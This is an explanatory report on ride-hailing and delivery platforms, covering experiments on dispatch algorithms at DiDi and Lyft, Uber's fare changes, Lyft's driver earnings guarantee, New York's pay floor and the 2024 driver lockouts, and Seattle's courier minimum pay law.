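For example, ten requests might come in when eight drivers are free. If a new algorithm gives priority to five of the requests at random, all five get a driver, and three drivers are left for the other five.

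| | Requests | Completed | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With priority | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Without priority | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Everyone has priority | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Nobody has priority | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Comparing the two groups suggests that priority raises completion by 40 percentage points. But if the platform gives priority to everyone, there are still only eight drivers, and completion stays at 80%. The apparent gain comes entirely from trips that moved from one group to the other.

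Errors of this size also occur in practice. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) cites studies in which the bias was as large as the effect. Airbnb guests who face a higher fee on one listing can book another, and *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) attributes at least 32.6% of one estimated effect on the platform to interference.

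Interference can also hide a benefit. If Lyft used its new algorithm for half its riders, the better spread of drivers across the city would shorten waits for the other half too, so the difference between the groups would understate the gain.

One remedy is to correct the comparison after the experiment. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021) does this for a test of driver bonuses at Lyft, where uncorrected estimates are sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. If a rider has five drivers nearby with the new bonus and three with the old one, the method doubles each group, to ten and six. A statistical model then predicts how likely the rider is to request a trip with ten cars nearby and with six. The corrected estimate depends on that model, and the paper acknowledges that some bias remains, for instance when drivers head for areas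 with surge pricing.

### Switching the whole market

The more common remedy for dispatch is a switchback experiment, which alternates a whole market between two algorithms in blocks of time. In the illustration, everyone has priority in one hour and nobody does in the next. Eight of ten requests succeed in both hours, so the experiment correctly measures an effect of zero.

In Lyft's published example of the schedule, a random draw for each pair of neighbouring hours assigns the new algorithm to one hour and the old algorithm to the other. Each region has its own draw. Every assignment is reversed the following week, so if Monday at midnight had the old algorithm in the first week, it has the new one in the second. This stops a busy Friday night from favouring either algorithm.

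Switchbacks have their own weakness, called carry-over. If the new algorithm sends a driver downtown at 8:55, the driver is still there at 9:05, when the old algorithm is running. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch to the new algorithm.

Suppose a settled market would complete 80 trips an hour under the old algorithm and 90 under the new one, and that every hour the market moves halfway towards the level of whichever algorithm is running. If the platform alternates the two in one-hour blocks, the number of trips swings between about 83 and 87 an hour, so the measured gain is 3.3 trips instead of 10. With four-hour blocks, the measured gain is 8.8 trips if only the last hour of each block is counted.

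Lyft therefore needed blocks of more than four hours, and it discarded the data from just before and after each switch. This made the tests slower, because a week contains 168 one-hour blocks but only 42 four-hour blocks, and having fewer blocks makes it harder to distinguish a small gain from chance. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) also recommends switching less often to reduce carry-over, and notes the further complication that other teams may be testing their own changes in the same market at the same time.

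Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues state that alternating tests usually underestimate long-term effects. But these tests can also overestimate them. If a new algorithm serves more riders by using up idle drivers, the old algorithm starts the next block with fewer idle drivers and looks worse than it is.

### The first deployments

DiDi tested its 2022 method for two weeks in five cities outside China, alternating it every three hours with a standard algorithm that ignored future earnings. Total driver income rose by 1.34%, and the share of requests that ended in a completed trip rose by 0.42%.

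These averages weight each city by its number of requests, and two large cities supplied 86% of them. Driver income rose by 1.98% and 1.26% in those two cities and by 0.28% in a third. It fell by 0.74% in one of the two smallest markets and rose by 0.15% in the other, and completion fell by about 1% in both. If each city counted equally, the average income gain would be 0.58%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that looking ahead helps little in a small city because there are few riders and drivers to choose between. They give no margins of error for the city results, so the small losses may be due to chance.

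In December 2021, DiDi made the method its main dispatcher in one large city. A comparison with 36 other cities estimated a 5.3% gain on an undisclosed mix of measures. The full rollout avoided carry-over because the city did not switch between methods, but it left the city without a control group of its own. According to the paper, seasonal changes may account for part of the difference.

Lyft ran its switchbacks for about a month in 2021, in most of its markets. The share of requests for which it could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of trips with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated that these improvements were worth more than $30 million a year in added revenue, and it introduced the algorithm everywhere later that year. Sébastien Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight (2023) that the improvement came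 from using drivers' time better. Azagirre and colleagues write that riders, drivers and the platform all benefited, a rare result. Their table of results has figures for riders and revenue but none for drivers' earnings, so the claim about drivers is the least well supported.

### Tests in 2026

DiDi has changed its dispatch system since 2022. When *GenMatch* replayed recent DiDi records from three cities, the 2022 method completed 0.5% to 0.7% fewer trips than DiDi's current production system. GenMatch's own method replaces the separate value formula and solver with a single model trained on completed trips. The model picks one rider and driver, removes both from the list, and repeats until no feasible pair is left.

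DiDi compared GenMatch with its production system in three cities for 14 days, switching between them every hour. It also tested a partial version that used GenMatch's predictions but kept the old formula and solver. GenMatch raised the completion rate by 3.86% and shortened pickups by 1.84%. The partial version raised the completion rate by only 1.93% but shortened pickups by 4.85%, so a company that cared most about short pickups would have chosen it over GenMatch.

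The live gains were also far larger than those in the replay. In the one city that had both, completion rose by 1.17% in the replay and 5.37% in the live test. Dispatch simulations may therefore be a poor guide to the size of an effect, even when they predict its direction correctly.

Another DiDi system from 2026 learns part of its objective from behaviour. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN-HOLD*, worked on the decision to hold back a possible match for a while in case a better one appears. In DiDi's earlier system, engineers had set the weights on completed trips, cancellations, waiting and driver effort by hand. The new one learns a score from past records. It takes two similar situations, such as two offers of the same request to different drivers, one of which led to a completed trip. If their scores are r₁ for the completed trip and r₂ for the other, the model's probability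 that the first is better is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the completed trips come out ahead.

DiDi tested a dispatch system for 28 days in five Brazilian cities, covering about 100,000 requests a day and alternating it with a baseline every 30 minutes. The completion rate rose by 0.57% and driver income by 0.64%, with increases in every city. DiDi now uses the system across Brazil.

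Drivers fared worse under reduced versions of the system. The version without extra training on difficult comparisons raised completion by 0.10% but lowered driver income by 0.26%. The version that kept feedback the full system discards as ambiguous raised completion by 0.17% and lowered income by 0.37%. The differences are small and come without significance tests, but in both cases a system trained to favour completed trips produced more of them while drivers earned less. Completion is only a proxy for a good experience, because a driver who accepts a poor trip when nothing better is available produces the same record as one who is happy with the job.

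The blocks in these tests lasted either one hour or 30 minutes, much shorter than Lyft's. Short blocks may suit a system that only delays matches, since many of its effects pass within minutes. But a 40-minute trip that starts in one half-hour block ends in a later one, and its driver becomes available only then.

### Maximising earnings or completed trips

In each of these live tests, the company compared two ways of pursuing much the same goals, whereas *Learn to Earn* (Chaudhari, Byers and Terzi, 2020) compared two objectives within one simulated market. The researchers used records of more than 232,000 New York taxi rides from one Monday in September 2015, divided the city into 250 zones, and trained a system to tell idle drivers where to wait or go next. Most of their experiments had 5,000 drivers.

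Under the first objective, the system maximised drivers' earnings after costs. With 5,000 drivers, they earned about $535 each over a simulated 24 hours, or roughly $12 a ride. Under the second, the system maximised the number of rides served, scoring each pickup as plus one and each unsuccessful wait as minus one, so a $10 ride counted as much as a $50 one. Drivers' average earnings per ride could be more than $1 lower under the second objective. The extra rides may have taken them to places where the next fare was worse or slower to arrive.

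Adding drivers narrowed the difference in rides served between the two objectives. Once there were more drivers than the city needed, both objectives met about the same demand, but the gap in earnings per ride remained. At that point the platform could have switched to the objective that paid drivers more with almost no harm to riders.

The simulation covers where idle taxis go but not who gets which job, and the comparison of objectives assumes that every driver follows the instructions. Fares stay fixed, and riders don't change their habits when service improves or worsens. The dollar figure is specific to New York taxis in 2015, but the mechanism behind it would apply wherever a platform counts rides equally and some destinations leave drivers stranded.

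DiDi's researchers have also varied the objective. In *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one type of dispatcher to minimise pickup distance in quiet periods and to maximise total fares in busy ones. Because they used each objective in different conditions, their results do not show what drivers would gain or lose if a platform switched from one to the other.

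Average pickup distance can mislead. In one simulated quiet period, a rival method had a shorter average pickup distance than the method being tested (1,246 metres against 1,306) but completed fewer requests (78% against 84%). The average covers only riders who got a car, so a method can improve it by leaving distant riders without one.

### Effects that short tests of averages miss

DiDi's main measure for drivers is their total income, which can rise without any of them earning more per hour. Suppose 100 drivers earn $20 an hour each, or $2,000 an hour together, and a better algorithm raises the total to $2,060. During a two-week test, each driver makes $20.60 an hour. If the higher rate then attracts three more drivers, 103 drivers share the $2,060 and each earns $20 again. Riders have more cars and the platform has more trips, but the original drivers have no lasting gain. After Uber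 changed its fares, hourly earnings took about eight weeks to return to their earlier level, longer than any of these tests ran.

A switchback experiment cannot measure how a new algorithm affects driver entry, even if it runs longer. People decide whether to start driving based on what they expect to earn over weeks, and during the test those earnings depend on both algorithms. Drivers who join because of the new algorithm also work in the blocks that use the old one.

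Learning raises the same difficulty. A driver who works a six-hour shift during a switchback with three-hour blocks works under both algorithms, usually without knowing it. Any habit the driver picks up, such as refusing trips to a certain suburb, affects both sets of blocks, so comparing them doesn't reveal its effect. The airport drivers in the queueing models refused trips because they knew what came next, but real drivers need time under a stable rule to learn that. Their response may also weaken the original gain. In another run of the New York simulation, only some drivers followed the system's advice. They earned more than drivers who relied on experience, but each earned less as more drivers followed the advice.

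An average also does not show who gained. If all drivers started with the same income, a rise of 1.34% could mean that everyone gained 1.34%, or that half gained 5% and the other half lost 2.3%. None of the headline results from DiDi or Lyft separates full-time drivers from part-time ones, or new drivers from experienced ones. Riders may lose out if they are going to neighbourhoods where drivers struggle to find work. The formula gives those trips a lower score, so these riders are more likely to wait when cars are scarce. The platforms could check this by comparing waits and unfilled requests by destination, using records they already hold.

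## Natural experiments with fares and pay guarantees

Lasting changes to fares and pay can reveal the slow responses that switchbacks miss. Platforms rarely introduce these changes everywhere on the same day, so economists can compare places that already have a change with places that don't have it yet. They call this a natural experiment because the company chose the places and dates for its own reasons, not at random. After Uber raised fares in the 2010s, drivers' hourly earnings rose and then fell back. After Lyft guaranteed drivers a share of fares in 2024, hourly earnings apparently rose by 18% or more.

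### Uber's fare changes, 2014 to 2017

Hall and colleagues followed uberX in 36 US cities for 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. For each city and week, they calculated a base fare, which is the price of a typical trip (6 miles and 16 minutes) without surge. Uber changed the base fare several times in every city. Most of the large changes were cuts, many of them in January 2015 and January 2016. The largest cut was 40%. Increases were smaller and less common.

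The analysis compares each city with its own past and with other cities in the same week, after allowing for a steady trend in each city. The results would be misleading if Uber had changed fares in cities where business was about to pick up or slow down anyway. Uber did make deeper cuts in cities where drivers were idle more of the time, but not in cities where idleness was getting worse. Winter weather does not explain the January cuts either, since in 2015 Tucson, Dallas and Houston got large cuts while New York, Boston and Pittsburgh got none. Earnings, utilisation and waits were also not already drifting before fares changed.

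| | Effect of a 10% rise in the base fare |
|---|---|
| Average surge multiplier | −2.1% |
| Utilisation | −7.2% |
| Median wait for a car | −5.9% |
| Hours drivers spent online | +4.8% |
| Hours riders spent travelling | −2.4% |
| Drivers' hourly earnings | +0.75% |

The earnings figure is what drivers received after Uber's commission but before fuel and other costs. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.5% to a rise of about 2%, so the true effect may be zero. Fare cuts had similar effects in the opposite direction.

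In the first week after a 10% fare rise, drivers' hourly earnings were about 6% higher. By the eighth week the gain had shrunk to about 1%, because drivers were spending less of their time with riders.

### Why hourly earnings fell back

When drivers receive a fixed share of the fare, their hourly earnings are the product of three numbers:

hourly earnings = price per busy hour × driver's share × utilisation.

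A driver's revenue from a busy hour, meaning an hour with a rider in the car, depends on the base fare and the surge multiplier. If a busy hour brings in $40, the driver keeps 75% and has a rider half the time (50% utilisation), the driver earns $40 × 0.75 × 0.50 = $15 an hour. If Uber then raises the base fare by 10% and the surge multiplier falls by 2%, because requests exceed available drivers less often, a busy hour brings in $43.12. If utilisation also falls by 7%, to 46.5%, the driver earns $43.12 × 0.75 × 0.465 = $15.04 an hour. Hourly earnings barely change because the falls in surge and utilisation offset the higher base fare (1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93 is about 1.00).

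This equation is true by definition, so it cannot explain why utilisation fell by just enough to cancel the rise. Hall and colleagues attribute the fall to free entry. Anyone with a suitable car can drive for as many hours as they like, so better pay brings more driving. Each extra hour online takes some trips from other drivers, which economists call business stealing. Drivers deciding whether to log on consider their own earnings and ignore the trips that others will lose, so they keep adding hours until the advantage has nearly gone.

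Suppose drivers in a city spend 1,000 hours online and carry riders for 500 of them. After the fare rise they spend 1,048 hours online and carry riders for 488, so utilisation falls from 50% to 46.6%. About two-thirds of that fall comes from the extra hours online and one-third from riders travelling less. Drivers already on the road supplied most of the extra hours. Hours per active driver rose by 3.4%, while the number of active drivers rose by 1.4%.

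The same thing happens among estate agents, who earn a fixed percentage of the sale price. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti found in 2003 that higher house prices did not raise agents' earnings in the long run, because more people competed for the sales. However, idle drivers are more useful than idle estate agents because they shorten riders' waits.

### Who gained from higher fares

Hourly earnings hardly changed, yet Hall and colleagues conclude that higher fares left drivers somewhat better off and riders worse off. They infer this from what people did. In their model, a driver's payoff from an hour online is

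(p − c) × x,

where p is the price per busy hour, x is utilisation and c is the extra cost of carrying a rider instead of waiting, including fuel, wear and effort. An hour of travel costs a rider

p + φ(x),

where φ(x) is the burden of waiting for a car, which grows as drivers get busier.

At very low fares, an increase helps both riders and drivers, because riders value the shorter wait more than the extra money they pay. At very high fares, a cut helps both, because drivers gain more from being busy than they lose on each trip. In between, drivers want higher fares and riders want lower ones. Uber's cities appear to have been in this middle range, since a fare rise led drivers to work more and riders to travel less.

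The conclusion about riders is easy to believe. After a 10% rise in the base fare and a slight drop in surge, a trip that used to cost $12 costs about $12.94, and a five-minute wait is 18 seconds shorter.

The case for drivers is weaker. They drive about 30% more slowly without a rider, which saves some fuel, but only about six cents an hour at the paper's assumed cost of 30 cents a mile. An hour with fewer riders is also less tiring. Even so, drivers' hours rose about six times as much in percentage terms as their hourly earnings, which is a very large response to a small reward. Some of the extra hours may not have been work, because Uber's records count drivers as online while they run errands or wait with a rival app open.

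Riders paid nearly 8% more per hour of travel and travelled 2.4% less, so their total spending rose by about 5%. This raised drivers' total pay and Uber's commission, but drivers also worked about 5% more hours. By the same reasoning, Uber's fare cuts reduced its commission in the short run. Hall and colleagues warn against reading Uber's pricing as an attempt to maximise current profit, since a ride-hailing service probably gets more efficient as it grows. A platform that aims to grow has reason to prefer low fares and busy drivers, although drivers would prefer the opposite.

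Two authors, Hall and Knoepfle, worked at Uber and held shares in it, and Horton's spouse was a former employee and shareholder. The research contract, however, kept Uber from reviewing the paper in advance. The finding that fare cuts leave hourly earnings almost unchanged is favorable to Uber, but the finding that they leave drivers worse off is not.

### Lyft guarantees a share

Uber's fare changes altered the price per busy hour but not the driver's share. Lyft changed the driver's share instead of the price. On 6 February 2024 it promised drivers at least 70% of what their riders paid each week, after external fees such as taxes, airport charges and commercial insurance. If a driver had received less by the end of the week, Lyft paid the difference. It also began to show drivers how much the rider had paid for each trip and how Lyft had divided the money. Before that, drivers saw rider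 payments only as a weekly total.

Lyft (2024) reported that external fees averaged 24% of fares. At that rate, if a driver's riders pay $1,000 in a week, $240 goes to fees and the driver is guaranteed 70% of the remaining $760, which is $532, or 53% of what the riders paid. In 2023, before the guarantee, drivers received an average of 88% of payments after fees, though about 15% of drivers fell below 70% in any given week and almost two-thirds did so at least once.

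Unlike most pay floors set by law, Lyft's guarantee limits how the company divides fares and sets no minimum for an hour of work. A driver who waits three hours for a single $20 trip is entitled to 70% of that fare after fees, and to nothing for the wait.

Lyft introduced the guarantee in 20 large markets and extended it nationwide in May. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) uses this staggered rollout to compare Los Angeles, which had the guarantee from the start, with two adjacent markets that did not. Lyft supplied records of about 47 million rides but did not fund the study, which follows 75,482 drivers for 25 weeks, 12 of them before the launch week. Drivers joined automatically when they first ended a trip in Los Angeles, and from then on the guarantee covered their trips everywhere.

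Drivers who work in Los Angeles differ from those who avoid it, so Li and colleagues made four comparisons. The percentages below are their estimates, converted with the formula they give.

| Comparison | Drivers | Weekly hours | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the scheme and similar drivers not yet in it | 55,219 | +33.3% | +75% |
| Drivers just inside the Los Angeles boundary and just outside it | 9,040 | +19.4% | +35% |
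| Drivers in the scheme and the same drivers a year earlier | 5,055 | +21.7% | +67% |
| The same, for drivers who had worked only in Los Angeles | 1,335 | +8.6% | +18% |

The paper's text gives 80.6% as the largest rise in hourly earnings, although none of the four main estimates converts to that figure. Lyft's hourly income from these drivers rose between 10.5% and 63.2%.

### Why the smaller estimates are more credible

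The guarantee alone was too small to raise earnings this much. Suppose the 15% of drivers below the floor in a typical week were receiving 60% of payments after fees. Raising them to 70% would lift the average share across all drivers from 88% to 89.5%, a pay rise of less than 2%. Shorter pickups and better-paid trips could also raise earnings, but they would have to account for nearly all of even the smallest estimated increase.

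Part of the gain may come from how the study treats weeks without trips. It includes every driver in every week and appears to record hourly earnings as zero when a driver has no trips. Average utilisation in the data is 34%, but dividing total hours with riders by total hours worked gives 73%, which suggests that the average includes these zeros. A driver who makes $30 an hour and works every other week would then average $15. If the same driver started working six weeks out of ten, the average would rise to $18, an apparent gain of 20% with no change in hourly pay.

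Another problem is that drivers entered the scheme by completing a trip, so everyone who joined in a given week was working that week, while some drivers in the comparison group were not. This alone would produce a jump in hours on joining that later faded. The measured effects did start high and taper off, which Li and colleagues attribute to the novelty of the policy. They applied the same labels to the previous year's records and found no significant effect on hours. But that check could not have detected the problem, because a driver's label for a given week in 2024 does not show whether they were driving in the same week of 2023.

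The comparison that produced the 8.6% estimate is less exposed to this, because it uses only drivers who were active before and after the launch date in both years. Its weakness is that Lyft was busier in 2024, with 23% more rides in the first quarter than a year earlier (Lyft, 2024). Some of the strongest growth continued trends from the second half of 2023. The study adjusts for demand, but the adjustment may not have removed the whole difference.

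The two studies also measure different hours. Li and colleagues could not see when drivers were online without a job, so they count only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the rider. Suppose a driver earns $150 in five such hours and waits three more between trips. The driver makes $30 an hour by their measure and $18.75 by the Uber study's, which includes waiting. If the waiting grows to five hours, the Uber measure falls to $15 while the Lyft measure stays at $30. Extra waiting brought Uber drivers' earnings back down, so the Lyft study could have missed the same adjustment.

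### Riders, and drivers who could see the split

Lyft's riders seem to have benefited modestly. They opened the app about 3% more often in Los Angeles relative to adjacent markets. In the busiest tenth of postcodes, completed trips rose by about 7% more than elsewhere, and in the busiest pickup areas waits fell by about 3%. Drivers' time became slightly more concentrated in a few places, so riders in quieter districts probably gained less. Li and colleagues call the result a "win-win-win" for drivers, riders and Lyft. The study adjusts for changes in fares but doesn't report whether fares rose, so its claim about riders is based on waits and use of the app.

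Drivers also seem to have used the new information to choose better trips. The share of their pickups in high-demand areas rose by 17%, and the share at rush hour by 7%. Drivers in the scheme cancelled slightly more of the trips they had accepted, and their riders waited about 2% longer between request and pickup. Li and colleagues suggest that drivers became choosier once they could see which trips left them a small share of the fare.

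This evidence is weak. Neither waits nor cancellations rose in the comparison limited to drivers who had worked only in Los Angeles. The increases in busy areas and at rush hour may partly reflect drivers working in more weeks, since a week without trips again seems to count as zero. Lyft also released other features on the same day, including one that let drivers review queued rides before accepting them and one that gave clearer guidance on finding rides at airports. Either could explain some of the change in which trips drivers took, if drivers in Los Angeles used it more than drivers in the adjacent markets.

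Separating the effects of the guarantee and the disclosure is harder still, because drivers got both at once. Li and colleagues split the drivers by past pay. The guarantee would have paid nothing to the 7,232 drivers who had received more than the guaranteed 70% in every week before the launch, yet their hours rose by 30.7%. Hours rose by 41.7% among the 47,987 who had fallen below 70% at least once. The researchers interpret this as evidence that both parts of the policy worked, and that disclosure may have mattered more.

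The 30.7% is a doubtful measure of disclosure. It comes from the broadest of the four comparisons and has all the problems of that method. A driver who has never needed a guarantee may also still value it as insurance. The difference between the groups is more informative, because those problems probably affect both. Drivers who stood to gain money increased their hours by about 8% more than those who did not. This difference could still reflect other differences between the groups.

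Drivers with steady hourly earnings raised their hours by 38%, while those with the most variable earnings showed no clear change, even though a pay floor would seem more useful to them. Li and colleagues suggest that people who dislike uncertainty both choose steadier work and value a floor more, though they admit their measure of this preference is "a little tenuous".

### One platform of two

Uber's fare changes affected nearly every ride-hailing driver in a city. As late as January 2016, Uber had about 85% of the American market, and there is some evidence that its competitors matched its fares. A driver who worked more after a fare rise was mostly competing with other Uber drivers for fewer trips.

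Lyft had roughly 30% of the market in 2024, according to Reuters' *Lyft guarantees weekly earnings to lure more drivers* (2024), and Uber did not match the guarantee. A driver who used both apps could accept more trips from Lyft and fewer from Uber without spending more time on the road. The study would count this change as extra hours because it measures only time on Lyft jobs. Lyft's riders would get shorter waits, and some of Uber's riders would switch to Lyft, which would keep Lyft's drivers busy.

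In a city where drivers work 30 hours for Lyft and 70 for Uber, an 8.6% rise in Lyft's hours adds 2.6 hours. If those hours all come from Uber, Uber's hours fall by 3.7% and the city's total doesn't change. If they all come from people's free time, the total rises by 2.6%.

Li and colleagues do not yet know which is closer to the truth. They are developing a method that uses drivers' movements between trips to identify those who multi-home. Early results suggest that these drivers responded more strongly, which would be consistent with drivers shifting hours from Uber to Lyft. Uber's records for the same weeks would settle the question, but the study has data only from Lyft.

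If Uber copied the guarantee, the result would depend on where Lyft's extra hours had come from. Drivers would have no new reason to prefer Lyft, so any hours it had taken from Uber would tend to go back. Drivers on both platforms would still get a small pay rise, but the Uber study suggests that longer hours would erase most of it within a couple of months.

### After the 25 weeks

The study's data end 12 weeks after the launch week. Drivers in Uber's markets took eight weeks to adjust their hours, so 12 weeks is probably long enough to capture that adjustment, but it is too short to show how Lyft would change the rest of its pay or whether it would keep the guarantee.

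Later figures on Lyft's market share conflict. Gridwise's *Lyft’s Shift* (2025), which uses trip records from drivers with the Gridwise app, reports that Lyft's share of American trips fell from 30% in January 2023 to 24% in December 2024. In 2024, bonuses grew from 5% to 11% of Lyft drivers' earnings, while base pay shrank from 84% to 78%. Weekly earnings fell by 13.9% and hours by 5.4%, so hourly pay appears to have fallen, although Gridwise describes it as steady. Lyft (2026), however, told investors that its American market share had grown over three years and had stayed above its starting point throughout. Neither source isolates the effect of the guarantee, and national figures could hide a gain in Los Angeles.

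Lyft has since dropped the 70% rule. Lyft's *An update for drivers* (2026) announced that from 1 May 2026 the company would cap its own fee at 30% of everything a driver's riders pay in a month. Lyft says its fee averages about 14%, so the cap should seldom apply. When it does, it protects drivers less than the old rule did. If riders paid $1,000 and external fees were $240, the old rule guaranteed the driver $532. The new one lets Lyft keep $300, which leaves the driver $460, or somewhat more because card-processing costs now count towards Lyft's fee.

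Lyft argues that a month gives a more complete picture than a week, because weekly figures may reflect short-term fluctuations. But averaging over a month lets good weeks offset bad ones. A driver who received 60% of payments after fees in one week and 80% in each of the next three would have got a top-up for the first week under the old rule, but none under the new one. In *Lyft Says It's Capping Fees at 30%*, a piece for a drivers' newsletter, Avedian adds that drivers now get any correction only after the month ends, and that the longer period makes it harder for them to tell which trips paid badly.

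## Minimum pay rules and how platforms adjusted to them

Lyft wrote its own guarantee and could drop it after two years. A company cannot drop a legal pay floor, but it can still adjust whatever the law leaves open, such as how many drivers it admits, how long they wait unpaid and how easily customers can tip.

### A floor that depends on waiting time

New York City has had a pay floor for Uber and Lyft drivers since February 2019. It followed a study that found 85% of them earning less than the equivalent of the minimum wage, according to a presentation by the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025), the city agency that regulates the industry. The floor applies to each trip but is meant to cover the time between trips as well. The Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) explains how. The formula starts with the cost of a trip's miles and minutes and divides it by utilisation:

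minimum pay = (miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) / utilisation.

If the per-mile and per-minute pay for a trip comes to $10 and drivers have a rider half the time, the minimum pay for the trip is $10 / 0.50 = $20. The extra $10 pays for the time drivers spend without a rider. If drivers have a rider 58% of the time, the minimum is $17.24.

Utilisation here is a single figure for all Uber and Lyft drivers in the city. Because the pay floor falls as drivers get busier, the Commission expected the companies to stop signing up new drivers when there was too little work. Its advisers also expected more shared rides, but these have fallen by about 95% since 2019.

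Until 2025, the companies could use a utilisation rate of 58% in the formula if the actual rate in the previous calendar year was at least 53%. If it was lower, they had to use the actual rate starting on 1 March.

| Utilisation last year | Figure used in the formula | Floor for a trip costing $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58% | $17.24 |
| 53% | 58% | $17.24 |
| 52.9% | 52.9% | $18.90 |
| 50% | 50% | $20.00 |

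The gap between 53% and 58% was supposed to protect the companies from small fluctuations. But if utilisation fell even a tenth of a point below 53%, the pay floor would rise by almost 10%. Between May 2023 and April 2024, actual utilisation was 53.3%.

### The lockouts of 2024

In May 2024 Uber began barring drivers from its app at unpredictable times, and Lyft later did the same, according to *Uber and Lyft face new NYC driver pay rules with 5% increase*. The companies had also locked drivers out in 2019.

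Suppose drivers are logged in for 1,000 hours and carry riders for 520 of them, a utilisation of 52%. If the companies shut drivers out for 19 of the idle hours, about 2% of the total, and the remaining drivers still serve every rider, utilisation rises to 520 / 981, or 53%. The floor for the $10 trip then stays at $17.24 instead of rising 11.5% to $19.23.

Commission chair David Do accused the companies of choosing to "game the system" in this way (*Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do*, 2025). The tactic apparently worked, because the minimum rates that took effect in March 2025 still assumed 58%. Lockouts could also spread from one company to the other, because drivers barred from one app crowded onto its rival, which then had more idle drivers and more reason to bar some of its own.

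The drivers' union told amNY that members had lost up to 25% of their income, and the Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* mentions drivers who reported losing nearly half. Losses that large were probably not typical. Trips on the two apps rose by 3% in 2024 and the minimum pay per trip did not fall, so much of what locked-out drivers lost must have gone to drivers still logged in. Drivers as a group lost the pay increase they would have received in 2025.

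Uber and Lyft objected that limits on lockouts would improperly interfere with their business. Lyft also argued that higher pay and falling demand would leave the city with too many drivers, forcing the company to raise fares and perhaps remove drivers from the platform. Fewer rides, it said, could then reduce drivers' total pay. The Commission replied that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without seeing sufficient evidence for them.

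### Removing the cliff

In June 2025 the Commission voted to use fixed utilisation figures in the formula. The per-minute part is now divided by 53.3%, and the per-mile part by 68.5%, the share of drivers' miles driven with a rider. Both figures come from the 12 months before the 2024 lockouts, and the Commission can change them only by making a new rule.

A company must also give drivers 72 hours' notice before barring them for a day. Once it has let a driver log in, it must keep the app open to that driver for 16 hours. Each breach carries a $500 fine. The rule makes exceptions for misconduct and for "excessive cancellation or non-acceptance of dispatches", so a driver who refuses too many trips can still lose access without notice. It also does not require companies to admit drivers who have had 72 hours' notice.

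A fixed utilisation rate removes the companies' incentive to lock drivers out, but also their incentive to keep drivers busy. If waits between trips lengthen, the companies pay no more per trip until the Commission acts.

The Commission described the change as a 5% raise, after first proposing 6.1%. The 5% is measured against 2024 rates, so it includes an inflation adjustment that drivers had already received in March 2025. The Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* shows that on 1 August the minimum per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241, because the formula now divided it by a larger number. The minimum per minute rose from $0.605 to $0.659, so the effect on a trip's minimum pay depends on the trip's speed.

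| Trip | Floor in July 2025 | Floor in August 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles in 30 minutes | $22.39 | $23.49 | +4.9% |
| 7.5 miles in 30 minutes | $28.76 | $29.08 | +1.1% |
| 20 miles in 30 minutes | $46.43 | $44.59 | −4.0% |

The minimum pay for any trip averaging more than about 19 miles an hour is now lower than it was in July. In comments on the Commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025), a follow-up rule, one driver wrote that many were earning less since August, and a driver of a wheelchair-accessible van complained of getting almost no long trips. The minimum rates rose by 3.36% in March 2026, in line with inflation.

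The decline in demand that Lyft predicted had not appeared by the end of 2025. There were 4.9% more trips in December than a year earlier, although average waits in January had lengthened from 4.8 to 5.4 minutes. Do credits the floor with raising full-time drivers' median earnings before expenses from $50,000 in 2019 to $63,000 (26%). Full-time yellow taxi drivers, whom the floor does not cover, gained 9% over the same period, even with a fare rise in 2022. This comparison favours the floor, but the two trades differ too much for it to show how much of the gain came from the rule.

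### Seattle's floor for each delivery

Seattle's minimum pay rule for app couriers took effect on 13 January 2024. For each delivery, the platform must pay at least 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, or $5 if that is more. For a 20-minute, 4-mile delivery, it must pay at least $8.80 + $2.96 = $11.76, not counting tips. Paid time runs from when the courier accepts the job to when they complete it, so the platform owes nothing for a half-hour wait before the next one.

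*Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) studies the law using Gridwise trip records from August 2023 to July 2024. It compares couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle before the law with couriers who had worked elsewhere in Washington State, where no such pay minimum applied. Most of its results concern people who had been delivering regularly.

The law raised base pay. Hoodline's *Seattle's Big Delivery Pay Hike Vanishes Before Drivers See It* (2026) puts the average at about $5 per delivery before the law and more than $12 after it. But tips, which had made up more than half of couriers' pay, dropped immediately. In Seattle, DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats added fees of about $5 per order, and Uber Eats stopped letting customers tip until their food had arrived. The fall in tips offset over a third of the rise in base pay.

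Couriers still earned more per delivery, but from the second month regular couriers made fewer deliveries, and An and colleagues found no effect on their monthly earnings. For example, a courier who makes 100 deliveries a month at $5 in base pay and $6 in tips per delivery earns $1,100. If base pay rises to $12 and tips fall to $3.50, the courier earns the same amount from 71 deliveries. *Seattle passed a law to pay gig workers more and it backfired*, a summary of the economists' findings, puts the actual fall in deliveries at 20–30% and reports that waits grew by about five minutes.

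An and colleagues found no sign that earning the same from fewer deliveries gave couriers more free time, though their estimates of hours are imprecise. Couriers spent more of their time on the apps waiting and drove further between jobs at their own expense. Few switched to driving passengers.

Total deliveries in Seattle fell, and newcomers did a growing share of them. An and colleagues attribute this to free entry, which had also wiped out the gains from Uber's fare rises. Couriers who had worked only occasionally did earn more per delivery without losing any deliveries, but they made so few deliveries that the gain in their monthly income was too small to distinguish from zero.

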